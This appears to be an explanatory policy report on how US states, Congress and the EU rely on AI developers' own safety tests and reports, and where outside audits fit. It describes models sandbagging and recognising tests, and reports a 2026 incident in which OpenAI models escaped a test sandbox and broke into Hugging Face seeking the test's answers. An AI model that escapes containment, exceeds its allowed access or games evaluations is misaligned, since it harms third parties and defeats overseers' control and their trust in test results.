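# Regulators' Reliance on AI Developers' Own Safety Tests and Risk Reports

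## Why regulators rely on developers' own tests

Most rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leave safety testing to the companies that build it. The developer, the company that trains a model and is responsible for it (the "provider" in EU law), runs the tests, judges the results and reports its findings to a regulator or the public. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A self-report is a result or risk judgement that a company produces about its own product. Much of what governments know about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, comes from self-reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

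*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, likens the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework" and says outsiders are right to be sceptical of it. Whether that scepticism is justified is partly a question of fact, so it helps to begin with what happens to a single test result.

### One result, from the test to the regulator

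Suppose a developer has trained a new model and worries that it might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The company has a safety framework, which is a published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. Under that plan, the company must add stronger safeguards before release if a model reaches a threshold of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The developer's staff have to choose a test. They could pay virologists to grade long written answers, or put novices in a real laboratory with and without the model, which would take months. Instead, they choose 200 multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The regulator will learn the name of this test and perhaps read a paragraph about it, but won't learn which other tests the staff considered and dropped.

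Running the test involves many small decisions, such as which version of the model to use, whether to remove its safeguards first, how many attempts it gets at each question, whether it may search the web, and how long it may reason. If the model scores 54%, the regulator sees that score and whichever settings the developer chooses to report, while the transcripts stay on the company's servers. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad finding.

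Since 54 is below 60, the company's own plan requires nothing more of it. A regulator can check that comparison, but it is harder to assess the 60, because the developer chose that number too and may never have explained why it isn't 50. Regulators usually don't get a numerical threshold at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, compared the frameworks of twelve developers. xAI and Magic tied their thresholds to benchmark scores, but OpenAI's top tier was a capability that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and someone at OpenAI has to judge when a model fits that description. Developers don't always use this discretion in their own favour. In 2025 several of them said that a new model had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards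 as a precaution.

The developer in the invented case now writes up the result in a system card, its report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and adds its judgement that the model gives amateurs no significant help. California's law requires a transparency report when a frontier model is released, and developers often meet this requirement with a system card. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a confidential document called the Model Report. Some developers also issue periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much risk their models and practices pose. A company may redact a document, or remove material from it, before publication. Sometimes it has good reason to, because a detailed account of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon is itself dangerous, but readers have to take the company's reasons on trust.

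The regulator ultimately receives a document, without the model, the transcripts or the earlier drafts. The document may already be becoming outdated, because developers keep adjusting their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions which were accurate at the time can become misleading "within days or weeks".

### Why governments accept this

Regulators rely on developers' own tests mostly because the alternatives require things that governments lack, most obviously information. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and they disclose only part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they sell, and nobody outside can test those without an invitation.

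Regulators also rely on developers' tests because independent checks can require a lot of computing power. Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so no outsider is going to build a copy to check the original. Even studying an existing model's behaviour can be expensive. In the summer of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of a model, and reported that METR relied on credits paid for by OpenAI, the company it was investigating.

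Governments are also short of specialists. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which offers its own method for filling this gap, argues that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They doubt whether governments can recruit and keep enough experts to do this for every important model as quickly as the models change.

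The pace of AI development is probably the strongest reason for this reliance. Models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and put into effect. Tests named in a statute might well be obsolete by the time it came into force, so lawmakers have tended to require developers to test and disclose but let them choose the tests. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make a more positive case for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out California's law. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and that compulsory disclosure is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The argument is reasonable, but it only works if the disclosures are true and fairly complete.

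### Four ways a report can mislead

If the model in the 54% example would in fact help an amateur grow the virus, the report could have gone wrong in four different ways.

The developer may have lied about a test result, for example by reporting a score of 54% when the model scored 66%. To catch the lie, a checker needs the original records or an employee who is willing to talk. A heavy penalty discourages companies from lying.

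A report can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the staff might have run another test, in which the model guided a novice through the whole procedure, and left it out of the report. Repeating the published test would not reveal the omission, because the score would again be 54%. The checker has to find out what other tests the company ran, through internal files, interviews, or a list of planned tests that the company had to file in advance.

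The developer may also have reported everything but tested under conditions that made the model look safer. For example, it may have given the model one attempt per question, no web search and little time to reason, when a patient amateur would have allowed it repeated attempts, web search and more time. Reading the records more closely helps only if they give these settings. The checker needs access to the model and the freedom to run the test differently. In an extreme case from another industry, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that cut emissions during official tests but not on the road.

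Finally, the staff may have made an honest mistake. Tests of AI models often fail to measure what their designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Experimenters have also seen models do worse on a test than they can do elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is probably in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The threat of a fine does little to prevent these mistakes, because the people writing the report believe it is accurate. A second test built on a different idea might help, as might comparing the results with what happens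 after release.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. A developer might allow one attempt per question to mislead readers or because its budget allowed no more, and the document would look the same either way. This ambiguity affects how much an outside check can establish. An audit, in the strict sense, is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. If that was right, even a good audit at the time could find errors and omissions but could not rule out serious deception.

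### The main answers

One approach is to keep developers' self-reports, publish them, and punish false ones. California does this, and Singer and colleagues defend a system in which companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. They trace this "trust but verify" idea to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and consider the current law a first step.

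Others want compulsory independent audits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in *Required Evaluations* (2024) that requiring independent evaluations, where the risk warrants them, provides a check on false claims. Business groups objected that there were no accepted standards and that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost is a serious objection for a small firm, but a weak one for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. Illinois now requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes. At the federal level, six companies have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to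 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Some people want the government to do the testing instead. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of three congressional bills, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Government testers can also lack independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's center for AI safety, a nominally independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House.

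The remaining answer is to make mistakes expensive, through liability or insurance. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, cite the standard with approval. But harm from AI is often hard to trace to a particular decision by the developer, and a company that doesn't expect anyone to trace the harm has less to fear from a lawsuit.

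People combine these positions and move between them. In a comment that the NTIA cited in 2024, OpenAI said voluntary commitments should suffice on matters such as pre-release testing. By September 2026, it was asking Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and required pre-release evaluations, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The choice depends largely on which kind of misleading report is most common. Penalties may greatly reduce outright lies, but they will do very little about honest errors. Catching those requires somebody other than the developer to run more and better tests.

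### Where the evidence comes from

Measuring how often self-reports mislead requires checking them against independent evidence, which has rarely been done for AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to assess the new disclosure laws' effects in detail, and it found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks. The evidence so far consists of studies of what developers publish, some attempts to repeat their tests, and a handful of reviews by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems or data.

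Older industries have a longer record of firms testing and reporting on themselves. Economists have worked out when a firm has reason to report truthfully, and researchers have compared factories' pollution reports with independent measurements. Engineers measured diesel cars' emissions on the road, and after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators reviewed the safety work that the US aviation regulator had left to Boeing's own employees. Unlike exhaust gas, the danger of an AI model has no agreed unit of measurement, so evidence from cars and factories is likely to be a better guide to lies, omissions and convenient test conditions than to honest mistakes about what a test measures.

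## What US laws require developers to report and what officials can check

No federal statute yet requires AI developers to report their safety tests, so the duties come from the states, mainly California. Its law on frontier models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own safety plan, follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments and avoid misleading people about them. It doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. State officials receive some of the documents, but the law gives officials very little power to check them.

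### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

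The documents deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged many separate users to harm themselves would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

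A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No official approves the framework, and a company can make it as undemanding as it likes. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also loosen its framework later. If a new model scored 66% against a threshold of 60%, the company could raise the threshold to 70%, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

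A company must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can comply without disclosing test settings or transcripts. The duty begins at release, so a company may use a model internally for months, for instance to write code or do research, without publishing anything about it.

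SB 53 lets companies redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to show it to anyone.

### What goes to the state

California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives two kinds of document. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. It is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

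The other is the critical safety incident report, which every frontier developer must send within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymized overview of them each year.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | What SB 53 lets officials do |
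|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Sue a company that doesn't follow it |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | Sue a large developer that omits it or misleads readers |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Read it in confidence; sue if it never arrives |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Review it and pass it to lawmakers or other agencies |
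| Whistleblower's report | Employees who work on these risks | Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues | Pass it to lawmakers or other agencies |

SB 53 does not let officials test the model or demand the data behind the summary for any of these documents. The Attorney General can use general powers under other California law to subpoena records, and can demand documents once a case is in court. But someone has to suspect a violation first, and a summary that leaves out a worrying result gives little reason for suspicion.

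### False statements, whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models or how the company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law.

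In the hypothetical virus test case, a developer that changed a score of 66% to 54% would clearly be in violation. A developer that left out a second, more alarming test might be too, although its lawyers could argue that the law requires only summaries. A case against a developer that gave its model only one attempt per question would be harder to win. Its staff could testify that they thought the test was fair, and the state would need an expert to persuade the court that no reasonable tester would have agreed. Honest mistakes about what a test measures are mostly lawful. It seems right not to penalize them, but this means the law does little to protect the public from them.

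Officials can't look for themselves, so they rely heavily on employees to report problems. If an employee who assesses or manages these risks tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections don't cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill in its final weeks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

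Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, which can't exceed $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that lied about its model would break the law but couldn't be fined under it.

The same committee analysis shows that lawmakers also dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, added the good-faith exception, and moved assessments of internal use from public to confidential reporting. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important within a year.

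### Why the July 2026 incident fell outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's research computers until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that the intrusion was connected to OpenAI's testing.

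KQED found that SB 53 did not require a report of this to the state. The law's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in this case. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

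Another category doesn't depend on injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception against the developer. OpenAI's better argument would be that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving someone, or that the episode didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, though a court might not accept either point.

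OpenAI disclosed the incident and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. If a similar escape did no damage outside the developer's own network, there might be no victim to announce it. The developer's next confidential summary of internal-use risk might mention the escape, but the developer would choose how to describe it.

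OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objected that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he allowed that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned the governor a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. Kimura's objection has limited force while the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger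 if lawmakers lowered that threshold.

Monitoring would help companies notice an escape, but a break-in that injured nobody could still go unreported unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state has already opened registration for covered companies. The bill New York's legislature originally passed was stricter. As ARI described it in November 2025, it would have required developers to keep reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic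 risks. The enacted law is closer to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, copies most of SB 53 but adds the audit that California dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state requires this. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, describes the audit rules. Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal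 controls, and disclose their own methods and conflicts of interest. Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary from the developer.

This goes well beyond California's law because someone outside the company sees the records. In the virus example, an auditor could find that the true score was 66%, or that the staff had run a second test and left it out. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, and doesn't have to decide whether 60% was a sensible threshold or whether multiple-choice questions were a good way to test for the danger.

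In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different sort of review, which the Assembly committee also describes. An evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could question the company. The evaluator would then publish its opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it agreed with the company's estimate of each risk. It could tell the public that a company's plan was inadequate even if the company had followed it fully.

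### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two more laws on the subject in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer that hires one gets a modest legal benefit, since if someone later sues it over harm from AI, a court may treat the audit as relevant to its liability but not conclusive. The criteria for approving these organizations are due by 1 May 2027.

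When the Assembly committee examined SB 813 in July, the bill called for a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. One would set out what an AI system needs to comply with existing state law, and the other would describe safety well beyond that minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge auditing methods in fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. The committee suggested that the bill's author consider more staff or specialist working groups.

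Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems in California will have to register from 2029 and meet standards of independence and reporting. Together the two laws should help people find competent auditors and make it harder for incompetent ones to stay in business. But neither law requires developers to have their systems audited, so developers could choose not to use the new auditors.

California may soon go further. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations need legislation. The governor-elect,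 Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry them out (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

### The argument over "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing, yearly audits and a way to shut models down. After the veto, Newsom convened the group of experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report's "trust but verify" approach was meant to manage serious risks without overburdening a young industry.

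Singer and colleagues defend that approach in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers write stricter rules. They add that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They also think it matters that California gets the details right, because other governments are watching. Those details include how much a framework must contain and how officials sort through incident reports. Some contributors have since moved to the institutions they wrote about. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, works at Anthropic.

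Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but this overstates what SB 53 does. The Office of Emergency Services can read what companies send, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law doesn't let either of them examine a model. Singer and colleagues do say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The California report was blunter, in a passage that ARI quotes: "Transparency alone is insufficient". It called for independent verification, citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The state enacted only part of the report's advice.

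Critics of the California law focus on its lack of outside checks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's accountability and governance provisions as vague because it requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. ARI predicts that enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so will reach only "fairly egregious cases".

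That prediction is plausible for omissions and convenient test conditions, which may leave no trace in a published document. It is less convincing when a company breaks a promise in its own framework, because outsiders can compare the framework with the system card. A watchdog group did this in early 2026 and accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation. This kind of check only works when a promise is specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the company kept it.

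Industry groups reply that compulsory audits would be premature. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework because its audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. It estimates that putting both in place would take years.

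The objection is strongest against the Illinois law, which requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices that the profession has barely begun to write. A company could pay for an audit that gave everyone false confidence. But auditors have little reason to develop standards for a service that nobody has to buy, and the 2028 start date gives them some time to prepare. Developers' views have also changed. In 2024 Anthropic thought it wasn't obvious what testing rules would be appropriate and wanted to experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a system patterned on aviation regulation, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. Who should choose and pay the auditors is a separate problem, and other industries offer better evidence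 on it.

### Federal deception law and the bills in Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some misleading safety claims under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

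The FTC's powers fill a gap in SB 53, because the agency can compel a company to produce internal records before bringing a case. But they are a poor substitute for routine checks. The FTC has to find a claim that misled consumers, and a developer could argue that the biology section of a system card doesn't affect which chatbot ordinary customers choose. A company that discloses little also makes fewer claims for the FTC to challenge. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it.

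The executive branch has been stopping some models before release, although no statute sets out how it should do this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Officials can therefore influence developers, but outsiders can't tell what evidence the officials ask for or how they judge it.

Congress has moved towards stronger rules in the second half of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with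 Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it still aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. In November, Trahan outlined a revised version that treats federal requirements as a minimum, but Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor.

By early December, the FRONTIER Act had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent verification organizations, whereas SAFE would use government evaluators. MONITOR would also require a licence for each advanced model before release. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive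 of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three has passed. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker of the House, has declined to rule out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

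## What the EU and the AI summits ask of developers

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand developers' records, test their models and make them withdraw a model from the European market. In its everyday work, the office still relies on developers to run most of the tests and write the Model Reports. Developers made safety promises at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, but nobody has the power to enforce them.

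### Two tiers of duties

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Article 53 applies to both. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give that documentation to the AI Office on request, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to do so properly. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are in the upper tier.

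Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers count the operations themselves and notify the Commission, so even the classification of a model as a systemic risk usually starts with a self-report.

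Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act doesn't describe a good evaluation in any detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills much of that gap with a Safety and Security chapter for developers in the upper tier. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, named Meta as the most prominent company that hadn't, and noted that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

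A signatory must first write a safety framework, finishing it at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company defines capability tiers for each major risk, lists the safeguards each tier would require, and argues that the remaining risk would be acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the company has to state in advance which further capabilities would concern it. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests fail to reveal everything the model can do.

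But the developer picks the tiers. In the virus example, it could still set its threshold at 60%, although it would have to justify the number to the AI Office.

Next, every signatory must complete a full risk assessment before release. It must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks. Its tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, though the estimate can be as loose as "moderate". If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

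The company's Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and supply more if the AI Office asks. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement and how it decided to proceed.

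Unlike California's summaries, the report should show whether the developer in the virus example had allowed only one attempt per question. Leaving out a second, more alarming test would break a specific commitment. But officials would still have to discover that it existed, and the sample transcripts might not help much. If four of 200 transcripts were alarming, a random sample of five would include any of them only about 10% of the time.

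The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office doesn't have to approve it. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official sees the full test results.

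Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety. With some exceptions, they must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models. They publish at most a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting rules, seems to count as such a breach.

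### When outsiders must test a model

Signatories to the Code must have independent outside evaluators test their models, but Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the Code describes two exceptions. A developer can skip these tests if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judging by benchmark scores and features such as architecture. It can also skip them if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

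The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates, since a long outside test of a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts' time, but it shouldn't cover a large jump in ability. The exception for a lack of evaluators is more worrying, because few people are qualified to do this work and the developer runs the search for them. The developer has to justify either exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object, but the model may already be on sale by then.

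The developer also chooses the evaluator and explains the choice. If the evaluator has written a report, the developer must include it, subject to confidentiality agreements.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning where it is available. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The duty to give access also has an exception for similarly safe models. Where it applies, it is probably one of the Code's most useful provisions, because evaluators who have a model with few safeguards can run tests that the developer didn't.

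### What the AI Office can do

Until August 2026, the AI Office needed developers' consent to examine their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman said at the time that the office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

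The office can now require documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92*. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when evaluating a model, request access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer doesn't learn which tests officials ran. When the Commission picks outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

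With that much access, officials could look for tests that a Model Report left out, rerun the virus test with web search and unlimited attempts, or build their own test.

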